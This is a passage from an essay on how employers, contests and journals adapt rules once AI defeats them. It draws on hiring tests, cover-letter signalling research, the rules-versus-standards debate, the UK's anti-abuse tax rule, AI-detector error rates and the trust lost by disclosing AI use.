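Later models have beaten Anthropic's published scores on the original test by a wide margin. In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026), four agents running Opus 4.6 shared notes and programs until they stopped improving. They reached 1,103 cycles, while a single agent reached 1,350. Paradigm lists 1,378 cycles for Opus 4.8 after three hours and 999 for Claude Fable 5 after four. At 999 cycles, the program takes about a quarter of a cycle per step, compared with 36 cycles at the start.

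Paradigm warns that its figures come from single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. The newer models' training data may also have included solutions, because the test has been public since January. It is also harder now to tell how far people are ahead of AI when there is no time limit, because people submitting to the leaderboard don't have to say whether a person or an AI wrote the program.

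None of these runs used the puzzles, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how newer models do on them. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) still described the puzzles as Hume's current version at the end of October, but the only result it mentioned was that Opus 4.5 had failed them. So it isn't known whether they still work. They may not, because Hume chose them for defeating one particular model and Anthropic has released several better ones. AtCoder had already stopped relying on problems that AI couldn't solve.

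### How other employers interview

Hume's test was an exception even at Anthropic. Until July 2025, the company barred applicants from using AI at any stage of hiring (Fortune, 2025). *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (Anthropic, 2025) replaced the ban with a rule for each stage. Applicants may use Claude to polish a written application they drafted themselves, but must do take-home tests and live interviews without AI "unless we indicate otherwise". Stating this default avoids the argument in the German university cases over whether students may use an aid that nobody has mentioned.

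Many employers prefer to supervise applicants while they take tests. In spring 2025, Orosz suggested in *Tech hiring*, a newsletter article for software engineers, that remote coding interviews might be ending and in-person ones returning. TechSpot reported that in an October 2026 survey of 1,500 employers by the jobs site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test from applicants, and around 70% had moved such tests to supervised or in-person sessions to keep AI out. Outright bans seem less common. *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration* (Demir, 2026) cites a survey by CoderPad, which sells interview software, in which 34% of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments.

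Other companies include AI in their interviews. Google began letting candidates use its Gemini model in technical interviews in 2026 and assesses how well they work with it, according to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The design company Canva replaced its computer science fundamentals round with a compulsory AI-assisted one in 2025, according to *A proposal* (2026), a post on the blog Seldo.com.

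The trading firm Jane Street is trying both. According to its *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, published in November 2026, some student candidates have had new rounds since the summer on designing software, checking code quality and producing code with language models. Most rounds are still traditional coding interviews without AI. The company looks for good instincts about software and thinks it can find them without a language model.

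Felix Rieseberg, another hiring manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026, though only for his own teams. In *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026), he writes that small coding exercises used to be a weak but useful predictor, but that Claude is now better at them and his most effective engineers succeed however well they do on such tests. If he is right, having an interviewer in the room won't make the coding interview useful again. It can ensure that the candidate wrote the code, but writing code by hand would no longer matter much to the job. Jane Street evidently thinks that writing code by hand still reveals something useful about a candidate. Neither Rieseberg nor Jane Street has published figures comparing the later performance of people hired in different ways.

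Rieseberg had not settled on a replacement. TechSpot reports that he was meanwhile looking through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that showed taste and careful thinking. Applicants can now build such prototypes with AI, so employers may also need to discuss the work with them.

Applicants with little experience have the most to lose if employers drop tests and rely on past work. Hume's original test let undergraduates prove themselves. Junior engineers' share of Anthropic's hiring has fallen from 27% to 9% since 2025, according to *A proposal*. The post attributes much of the wider fall in junior hiring to employers not knowing how to interview for the changed job. AI has also taken over some of the work juniors did, so better interviews might not restore all of those jobs. The post suggests giving candidates one language model that plays a customer and another to build with, then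 seeing who works out what the customer needs.

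## Cover letters and mass job applications

Employers usually read what applicants have written about themselves before testing anyone. Suppose an advertisement asks for "a letter explaining why you want this job" and doesn't mention AI. If an applicant pastes the advertisement into a chatbot and sends the reply, this is letter compliance, because the applicant has supplied the letter but the employer wanted to learn who was interested and suitable.

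### Why a letter could be informative

Economists use *costly signalling*, an idea Michael Spence applied to job markets in 1973, to explain why such letters used to be valuable. An observer can learn something from an action if it is easier for the people the observer is looking for than for everyone else.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, of whom 20 are keen and able and 80 are weak. The strong applicants know the work and can each write a tailored letter in one hour, while the weak ones need four. If every applicant is willing to spend up to two hours for a better chance of an interview, the strong ones will write tailored letters and the weak ones will send a standard letter. An employer who interviews only people with tailored letters will therefore meet only strong applicants, even if the letters contain nothing useful.

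Now suppose a chatbot can write a tailored letter for anyone in one minute. All 100 applicants send one, and an employer who picks among them has a 20% chance of finding a strong applicant, the same as choosing at random. Applicants still can't safely stop sending tailored letters, because a standard letter now suggests that the applicant wouldn't spend even a minute on it.

### Evidence from Freelancer.com

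Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024.

A language model marked the proposals on nine questions. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

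Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26. By spring 2024, the same difference was worth only about $15. Higher scores also stopped predicting that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Even before ChatGPT, workers took an average of only about a minute and a half from opening a job post to applying, though the same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

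Galdin and Silbert observed those patterns, but they had to infer the effect on who gets hired because no database records ability. They estimated ability from workers' prices and the time workers spent applying, assuming that abler workers find it easier to produce a good proposal. They then simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible records such as ratings explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in ability, and abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily win on price. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for getting weaker workers.

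The 19% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if proposals became worthless, but employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. The simulation also leaves out AI's effect on the work itself, which may now allow a weak programmer to do a decent job.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same site around the launch of its writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those of the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, although workers used the tool for only about 17% of letters. The link between a worker's record on the site and a reply strengthened by 22%. Employers who had hired recently discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they knew what applications used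 to look like.

The tool's benefit to the people who had it is less clear. The September 2025 version of Cui and colleagues' paper reported that access raised the chance of a reply. Their November 2026 revision still estimates a 5% increase but calls it only suggestive, because the result depends heavily on assuming that workers with and without access would otherwise have followed the same trend.

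The two studies use different measures and agree about the decline, but both examined the same website. An employer filling a permanent post will normally interview candidates, so a misleading letter does less harm. There is some evidence of the same loss of trust elsewhere. *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications* (Kragh, 2026) describes Norwegian research in which many employers no longer trusted the letter as a basis for choosing candidates.

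### When help reveals ability

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) followed 480,948 people who joined an online job market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that flagged mistakes in their profiles, which served as CVs, and suggested corrections. Employers were 8% more likely to hire them than the other half. Employers rated the workers they hired from the two groups almost identically, at 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten, which suggests that the software hadn't disguised weak workers as strong ones.

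The researchers conclude that clear writing helps employers see ability that is already there. A spelling mistake in a list of past jobs mostly makes the list harder to read. The experiment could have missed a small drop in quality among the extra people hired, and it can't show whether they displaced other applicants. Still, it is good evidence that writing help doesn't always mislead employers.

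It is also compatible with the later studies, because the software of 2021 corrected what people had written but had no information about which job they were applying for. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but did not detectably pay for the four general qualities, including clear English. A program that supplies only those qualities therefore removes little that employers were paying for.

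Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, offer a model of when help reveals ability and when it hides it. The quality of an applicant's pitch is

$$s = a + e + g + \varepsilon,$$

where *a* is effort, *e* is expertise, *g* is the boost from AI and ε is luck. The employer sees only *s* and wants to know *e*. In the model, everyone ends up making the same effort, so what matters is how *g* relates to *e*. The next table uses invented numbers, in which expertise and luck vary equally (a variance of 1 each) and the boost varies less (0.25):

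| Who gains most from AI | Share of differences in expertise that pitches reveal |
|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 50% |
| Gains unrelated to expertise | 44% |
| Weaker applicants (covariance −0.25) | 32% |
| Experts (covariance +0.25) | 57% |

Even when AI helps experts and weak applicants equally, it makes pitches less informative, because some people are better at using it and employers can't tell that skill from expertise. Employers benefit only if AI helps experts noticeably more. If it helped weak applicants so much that their pitches became better than the experts', a polished letter would be a useful warning sign, much as complex prose was among AI-assisted preprints.

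Cowgill and colleagues tested the model by having job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors then judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. Access to ChatGPT increased errors in these judgments by 4% to 9%. But it reduced errors about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because it helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. Presumably, the experts' English had made their knowledge harder to recognize.

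Two Dutch field experiments suggest that a better cover letter may not help the applicant. *Labor market signals* (2026), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, reports that language models improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but brought no more invitations to interview. Most of the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters care little about. According to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*, the explanation of the applicant's motivation hardly changed. That may change, since a current model can write a specific and plausible motivation from a few facts about the applicant.

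### More applications and more weight on work history

The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data received 28.9 applications before ChatGPT and 62.7 afterwards. Applications per worker rose much less, from an average of 10.4 to 12.8. The rest of the increase came from having 46% more workers applying and 17% fewer jobs in the sample. AI may have attracted some of the additional workers, but the figures don't show how many.

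The researchers estimated that employers considered about 17 applications per job instead of 12, but that was a smaller share of the applications they received. Freelancer.com already limited how many jobs members could apply for. In 2023, the monthly limit was six for free members and 100 for those who paid $8.95.

*Better Together* (2025), an experiment with AI-led interviews, advertised for a junior front-end engineer (someone who builds the part of a website that users see) and received 34,493 applications. A recruiter who spent one minute on each would need about 72 eight-hour days.

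An employer in that position has good reason to look first at work history, as those on Freelancer.com began to do. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) shows mathematically why this can be the best policy when the time applicants waste is taken into account. In its model, employers see credentials and work history, and applicants can also submit reports, such as letters or take-home tasks, that they can inflate. Some people can inflate their reports more easily than others. The more this ability varies among people with the same credentials, the less an employer can learn from a good report. When it varies enough, the best policy is to select almost entirely on credentials.

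Such a rule is hard on beginners. Qian and Yu therefore propose hiring people with strong credentials without asking for a report, and giving some of the others the option of qualifying with one. The employer sets the requirement so high that meeting it isn't worthwhile for a weak applicant, even one who is very good at inflating reports. This assumes that there is a limit to how much applicants can inflate a report, which is doubtful for a cover letter and more plausible for a supervised skills test. Qian and Yu also assume that skill at inflating reports is unrelated to ability, but several of the experiments found that AI helps weaker applicants most.

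### What employers tell applicants

In early 2025, Anthropic's application form asked applicants to "please do not use AI assistants during the application process" (Willison, 2025). The company said it wanted to understand applicants' interest in it "without mediation through an AI system" and to judge how well they communicated unaided. Applicants had to answer "Yes" to show that they agreed. 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* notes that the request covered both marketing and engineering jobs.

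Anthropic's application form came close to stating the purposes of its AI rule, but the July 2025 revision gave up one of them, which was to see applicants' unaided writing. Applicants may now polish their own first drafts with Claude. Anthropic says it wants to see people's "real experience" and tells them to use AI to refine their ideas, not replace them. But one of its sample prompts asks Claude to compare a CV with the job description and identify which experiences to highlight. That is a large part of tailoring an application, which employers on Freelancer.com had valued. The new rule is more lenient but not much easier to enforce, because Anthropic can't see who wrote the first draft either.

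The UK civil service puts more emphasis on whether an application is true. Civil Service Careers' *A candidate’s guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment* lets applicants use AI to clarify their ideas, check their grammar and structure examples from their own careers. They may not use it to invent or exaggerate experience, paste in generic answers, complete ability tests or answer interview questions. They must confirm that what they submit is true, and the service may reject applications that use AI inappropriately.

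The ban on made-up claims should last, because it applies whether a person or a chatbot wrote them, and an interviewer can ask about a project the applicant claims to have led. HMRC, the tax authority, relies on this in its guidance, Civil Service Careers' *Artificial Intelligence in recruitment*, which warns that interviews will show whether the application matches the person. The ban on generic answers is weaker, since a chatbot given a few true details will produce a specific answer. Some public bodies are stricter about the consequences. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Using artificial intelligence (AI)* treats any breach of its AI policy as a matter of integrity that may disqualify a candidate.

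### Applicants who obey an unenforceable ban

An applicant who obeys a ban like Anthropic's first one loses time. At an hour per letter, they can write ten letters in ten hours, while someone with a chatbot sends 600. Even if each chatbot letter were a tenth as likely to lead to an interview, the chatbot user would get six times as many interviews.

Honest applicants may also get less credit for letters they write themselves, because an employer who can't tell which letters involved AI has little choice but to discount them all. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and replies weakened by 70% for letters written with the site's tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some applicants in the second group had probably used ChatGPT instead, so the loss for wholly human letters is uncertain.

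The penalty could be larger when software reads the applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots were common, had several language models rewrite them, and asked the same models to choose between versions. Most models preferred their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. The models tested are now old, and measures such as telling the model to ignore a CV's origin reduced the bias. But *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI evaluators still favoured certain models' writing, regardless of the candidate's quality.

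Applicants who honestly forgo AI may lose little when humans read their letters, since AI-assisted letters won no extra interviews in the Dutch experiments. Honesty may even help, because recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written without them. To benefit, an applicant has to convince the recruiter that no AI was involved. Answering "Yes" on the form isn't enough, because people who used a chatbot can give the same answer.

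## Ways to rewrite a rule and the evidence for each

When a rule no longer works because of AI, the people who made it have to decide how much of its replacement to settle in advance. They can write a *rule* in the narrow sense, such as "no AI-generated text", or a *standard*, such as "substantially the entrant's own work", which leaves more for the judges to decide.

### Drafting costs and the life of a rule

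The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to create, because its makers have to work out the answers before any case arrives. A standard costs more to use, because everybody who wants to follow it, and everybody who has to apply it, must work out what it means. In its simplest form, the argument is that a detailed rule pays only if the number of cases, *n*, is large enough:

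$$n > \frac{\text{extra drafting cost}}{\text{saving per case}}$$

Suppose a photography contest can either ask for "substantially the entrant's own work" or spend 60 extra hours writing a rule on which editing tools it allows. It gets 15 disputed entries a year, and the rule saves an hour and a half on each. The organisers need 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40 disputes to break even. Over five years they will have 75 disputes and save 112.5 hours, so the rule is worth writing. If a new AI model makes the rule obsolete after one year, it will have saved only 22.5 hours and the organisers will have to draft another.

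A capability jump therefore matters because it shortens a rule's life and so reduces *n*. If a jump has a chance *p* of spoiling the rule each year, the rule lasts 1/*p* years on average and, at 15 disputes a year, settles 15/*p* disputes. That exceeds 40 only if *p* is below 37.5%. It may well be higher for AtCoder, which has had to change its AI rules repeatedly.

The calculation so far leaves out the entrants' time, which Kaplow also counts. If 1,000 people enter each year and a clear rule saves each of them three minutes of wondering what is allowed, that is another 50 hours. The rule then saves 72.5 hours in its first year, which is more time than it took to write. The organisers of a large contest can therefore have good reason to write a detailed rule even if they don't expect it to last.

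Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out beforehand what it requires. He also treats the amount of detail as a separate question. "No AI" is a rule, but it takes a minute to write, so its makers lose little if it fails. The harm falls instead on the people it disqualifies for using a spelling checker.

### Purpose clauses and tax avoidance

A purpose clause is one way to deal with conduct that nobody foresaw. This approach has a long history in tax law, because people have always looked for arrangements that fit the words of a tax statute but defeat its aim. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule to counter them. Britain introduced its version, the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR), in 2013. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it lets HMRC, the tax authority, counteract arrangements that are within the letter of the law but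 are not what Parliament intended.

The GAAR applies to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", in the statutory wording quoted by the tax publisher Ross Martin, and HMRC has to show that a scheme meets this description. Tax lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if a sensible person could think the scheme reasonable, even if the judge does not.

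The organisers of the essay prize could adopt a similar clause: "This prize is for people who write well. We may refuse an entry that nobody could reasonably regard as the entrant's own writing." This would let them refuse an essay that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request, but not one whose author had used a spelling checker. They also could not refuse an essay if the entrant had asked a chatbot for an outline and then written every sentence, because sensible people disagree about outlines. The clause covers only the clearest abuses so that doubtful cases are treated fairly.

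Stating a rule's purpose also works only if the organisers know what they want. A clause that states two purposes, such as finding local talent and getting a good poster, leaves the judges without guidance when the two conflict.

### Fair notice

The main objection to purpose clauses is that people should be able to find out what is forbidden before they do it. The GAAR has several safeguards that address this. An advisory panel independent of HMRC gives its opinion on a proposed use of the rule before HMRC can issue a final notice. According to a UK government note on the measure, the rule covers only arrangements entered into after it became law. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), which the panel approved, devotes a whole part to examples. A contest could copy all of this fairly easily by publishing six examples and asking somebody outside the organisation to review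 any disqualification.

Tax lawyers doubted that this was enough. The barrister Graham Aaronson had originally proposed a rule aimed at highly artificial schemes. In *The GAAR* (2012), the law firm Macfarlanes argued that the government's version tested reasonableness instead and could unsettle ordinary tax planning. It called the guidance a "valiant attempt" that failed because HMRC considered avoidance unreasonable by nature. Phillips and Stewart argued in *Tax Journal* (2013) that anyone whose affairs didn't closely match an example or HMRC's established practice still couldn't be sure where they stood. That problem is worse with AI, since examples written for one year's software may match very little of the next year's.

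### Whether people judge by words or purpose

In the restaurant-dog experiment, people gave more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose. The same researchers also asked 200 volunteers about everyday rules such as "no shoes in the house", which a host had made to keep the floor clean. The volunteers judged the rule violated about 62% of the time when someone broke its wording harmlessly, for example by trying on brand-new shoes, but only 22% of the time when someone followed the wording and defeated the purpose, for example by walking in with muddy bare feet.

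*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) found the same preference for the letter of a rule across 15 countries, although its strength varied a good deal. It was stronger among legal experts, who were more willing to set aside their moral opinion of what the person had done. People also favoured the literal meaning more when they played a game in which two players gained by giving the same answer but couldn't talk to each other. People who disagree about a rule's purpose can still agree about what its words mean, which is a good argument for clear wording in a contest whose entrants come from many countries.

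Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people blame somebody for violating a law's spirit even when that person has obeyed its letter. The way organisers ask whether an entrant broke a rule may therefore affect the answer. In another of the restaurant team's experiments, volunteers rated on a seven-point scale whether somebody had broken a rule. When they were not asked about blame, they gave harmless breaches of the rule's wording 3.46 and violations of its purpose 3.54. When they also rated blame separately, the rating for breaches of the wording rose to 4.58, while the rating for violations of the purpose barely changed, at 3.45. A prize committee could therefore vote separately on whether an entrant broke the rule and whether the entrant behaved badly.

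The volunteers in these experiments knew each rule's purpose only as background. A purpose clause puts the purpose in the rule's text, so people who go by the wording can also consider the purpose. This should make disqualifications easier to accept, though the experiments don't show by how much.

Organisers can also look for unclear cases before they publish a rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier research in which language models' judgments about rule violations correlated very closely with people's. Someone drafting a clause could give a model forty awkward cases to see which ones are hard for it to judge, though people would still have to decide them.

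### Bans and detector errors

A ban gives clear notice, but somebody has to find out who broke it. Many organisers would like to use an AI detector, but a detector can flag human writing (a *false positive*) or fail to flag AI writing (a *false negative*).

Two studies from 2026 tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on texts of known origin. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took 3,499 peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them or write new ones. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, did much the same with abstracts of academic papers. They also ran the results through a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites AI text to get past detectors. The abstracts in this table date from 2013 to 2015:

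| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 0% | 1% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human reviews polished by AI | 3.1% | 3.4% | Saha and colleagues |
| Reviews written by AI | 98.3% | 95.8% | Saha and colleagues |
| Human abstracts | 0% | 0% | Karr and colleagues |
| Human abstracts lightly rewritten by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | Karr and colleagues |
| Abstracts written by AI from the full paper | 97.4% | 84.3% | Karr and colleagues |
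| All the AI versions after a humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% | Karr and colleagues |

Both detectors very rarely flag people who wrote without AI. They may have seen the old reviews in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are, but a much larger test had a similar result. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran a newer version of Pangram on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when nearly any flag should have been a mistake, and Pangram flagged two. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 7,800 prize entrants who wrote without AI. But it missed 29% of the machine-written texts in languages other than English.

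The harder cases involve people who had some help from AI. Suppose a prize with 1,000 entries allows AI polishing but not AI writing. 100 entrants submit AI-written essays, 300 write their own and have AI polish them, and 600 use no AI. At Saha and colleagues' rates, GPTZero would flag 96 of the cheats. It would also flag six of the unaided entrants and ten of those who had AI polish their work, so about one in seven flagged entrants would be honest. If only 20 of the 1,000 cheated and a third of the rest used AI to polish, 18 of the 37 flagged entrants would be honest, or nearly half.

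Karr and colleagues' rates are far worse for the people who polished. At those rates, GPTZero would flag 113 of the 300 in the first example and catch only 84 of the 100 cheats. Some of the difference must come from the instructions, because Saha and colleagues told the models to keep the structure and meaning, while Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human. Many honest entrants would type something like the second request. *Light editing* covers both requests, and a rule that permits it probably can't be worded precisely enough to show which one is allowed.

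The two studies' results differ even more for disguised text. After Saha and colleagues had AI-written reviews paraphrased to evade detection, Pangram still found AI involvement in 92.8% of them and GPTZero in 86.7%. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer, which got more than 96% of AI versions past either detector. They didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate or readable. It seems safest to assume that a determined cheat can find a tool that evades detection.

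How an organiser uses a detector also affects how many honest people it flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false positives increased about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. Requiring two detectors to agree protects honest people but lets more cheats through. In a sample of 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that GPTZero's verdict differed from Pangram's on 118. Pangram had labelled 108 of those AI-written, while GPTZero labelled them human-written.

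Longer texts may give better evidence. The NeurIPS conference rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions to its 2026 position paper track, partly because Pangram flagged a large share of the passages in each. Saha and colleagues think the error rates they found don't necessarily count against such decisions, because polishing alone is unlikely to make a detector misclassify most of a paper's passages. But an author's style that causes one such error could cause the same error in many passages.

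These figures support a total ban over a partial one. Under a total ban, a detector is right to flag an AI-polished essay, and people who use no AI run little risk of being wrongly flagged. If the ban exempts polishing, most of the detector's mistakes involve the people the exemption is meant to protect. But a total ban also forbids harmless help, and even then a flag shouldn't settle a case alone, as the Caine Prize's review of its winner showed.

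### The penalty for admitting AI use

Under a disclosure rule, people report what they did, which avoids these errors. This assumes that they lose little by answering honestly. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people who disclosed AI use were always trusted less. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked it.

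Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but people lost even more trust when somebody else exposed them. Whether to admit AI use therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admission lowers trust in an author by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. The author does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 60%. If the organisers add a sanction for concealment that is as bad as losing another 150 points, the threshold falls to 10%. Without a sanction or a real chance of discovery, a disclosure rule mostly penalises people who would have been honest anyway.

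The penalty for disclosing AI use may depend on how much the AI did. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to the ICLR conference and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated each version. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. All six reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ones when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' supervision. In a simulation where one of these reviewers decided alone, disclosing the agent's role led to the rejection of an extra 8% to 18% of otherwise accepted papers.

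Human reviewers may react differently, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has changed only the statement and measured human reviewers' ratings. A partial exception to the penalty comes from *LLM or Human?* (2026), in which machine-learning experts compared abstracts written by people, written by a model, and written by people then edited by a model. According to Leysen and colleagues, readers who knew which was which rated all three higher than readers who had to guess, and most often preferred the edited one. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) suggests this is because readers who get no statement speculate about where the text came from, and a statement ends that speculation.

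How organisers ask about AI use also appears to affect whether authors disclose it. Only about 0.1% of the papers that He and Bu checked disclosed AI use, but 64% of submissions to ICLR's 2026 conference included a statement. For 2027, ICLR made the section compulsory. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of the resulting statements, and none reported using no AI. In 24 of them, the authors admitted that AI had done some of the research largely on its own. AI researchers may be unusually relaxed about disclosing this, but journals could easily try a compulsory question. It should list specific tasks, since some authors wrote that AI had assisted "with writing this paper", which could mean almost anything.

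### Supervision, caps and separate categories

Supervision gives the best evidence of who did the work, but it is expensive and hard on people who can't easily travel. Organisers can reduce both problems by supervising only where the result matters. If a contest with 3,000 online entrants brings the best 30 into a room for the final, it supervises only 1% of them. Someone who cheats online can still take an honest entrant's place in the final, but can't easily win a prize.

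A volume cap limits the organiser's workload but does not prevent cheating. It lets the organiser calculate the worst case. If 5,000 people can each send two papers, at most 10,000 will arrive. The worst case can be far above the usual load, as arXiv's first capped month suggests, and organisers who can handle only 6,000 papers need another measure as well. Lowering the cap to one would reduce the maximum to 5,000 but penalise everyone with two good papers.

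Separate AI categories have the least evidence to support them. They let an organiser accept AI work without making other entrants compete against it, which should reduce resentment. But they rely on entrants to choose the right category, and unequal prizes can encourage them to lie. If the human category pays $1,000 and the AI category pays $100, someone with an AI picture could win $900 more by entering it as human work. Equal prizes would remove that incentive, though some entrants might still lie because they want to be seen as painters.

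### Accountability and discretion

Another option is to make a person accountable for the work, as medical journals already did with authors. This is much less useful for an essay prize, because an entrant can take full responsibility for an essay that a chatbot wrote. It also works only if the person signing can check the work. A lawyer can look up twelve citations in an hour, but a scientist who signs for a 900-page analysis by an AI agent may be accepting blame for mistakes that no one person could have found.

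A discretion clause lets the organisers decide cases that the rules don't cover, as the Clay Mathematics Institute can with its million-dollar prizes. It takes almost no effort to write and doesn't go out of date. But the people who use it may treat similar cases differently, perhaps without noticing.

An experiment on "phantom" rules, which authorities seldom enforce, shows how this can happen. Participants watched a game in which one player divided some money and broke such a rule, The Psychologist reports. They were much more likely to cancel the game if the player had kept most of the money than if the player had shared it fairly, although the breach was the same. An AI ban that organisers enforce only after complaints similarly gives them a lawful reason to disqualify anyone they or the public already dislike. This makes it harder to dismiss the complaint that accusations of AI use fall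 mainly on writers who aren't white.

Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing their reasons for each decision. After a few years, the published decisions begin to serve as a rule based on real cases. Organisers lose some flexibility this way, and they may regret an early decision about software that soon changed.

### Which methods rely on a guess about AI

Several of these methods would work equally well if AI improved a great deal. Others would not:

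| Method | What has to stay true | A guess about AI's limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that lists permitted tools | The tools go on doing roughly what they do now | Yes |
| Tasks chosen because AI fails at them | AI goes on failing | Yes |
| Ban enforced by a detector | AI writing remains recognisable | Yes |
| Purpose clause | The organisers know what they want | No |
| Disclosure rule | People answer honestly, and their answers still differ | No |
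| Supervision | Supervisors can keep outside help out of the room | Hardly |
| Volume cap | The organisers can tell one person from two | Hardly |
| Separate categories | Entrants sort themselves honestly | No |
| Personal accountability | The person signing can check the work | Partly |
| Discretion clause | People trust whoever decides | No |

A method can have "No" in the last column and still be a poor one. A disclosure rule will still work however capable AI becomes, but the organisers may learn nothing from it because everybody ticks the same box. A method that relies on a guess can be worth using for a year or two, but the organisers should know that they are guessing.

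### Expiry and review dates

The obvious precaution for a rule of that kind is to give it a date. A rule with a *review date* stays in force unless its makers change it, so it can stay in place after it is outdated if they are too busy to review it. A rule with an *expiry date* lapses unless they renew it, which suits restrictions that organisers meant to be temporary. If arXiv's cap had an end date, the people who wanted to keep it would have to make their case again. A review date is safer for a rule that people would miss, such as a ban on AI in a supervised exam.

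How often a rule is reviewed should depend on how soon the assumption behind it is likely to fail. If there is a 30% chance each year that a jump in AI capability will make the assumption false, the chance that it still holds is 70% after one year, 49% after two and 34% after three. An organiser who reviews such a rule every three years will probably find that it has already stopped working.

There is little direct evidence that review dates work, because most of the institutions described here changed their rules only after an embarrassment. The Maryland State Fair's experience suggests that a date isn't enough. It publishes its photography rules afresh for each fair, which amounts to an annual review, yet the permission to "go hog wild" with Photoshop was the same in 2024 and 2026. Somebody also has to test the rule. A volunteer could probably have done this in an hour by typing a few requests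 into an image generator and entering the results in a mock contest. Anthropic does a more demanding version of this check by giving its hiring test to its newest model before applicants see the test.

Organisers who can't predict when AI will improve can tie the review to an event instead, such as the first time a public model wins the mock contest. They should still apply any change only to later entries, as the GAAR did with tax schemes. If a contest opens in March and the organisers discover a gap in its rules in May, they can announce a new rule at once, but the people who entered in April relied on the old one.
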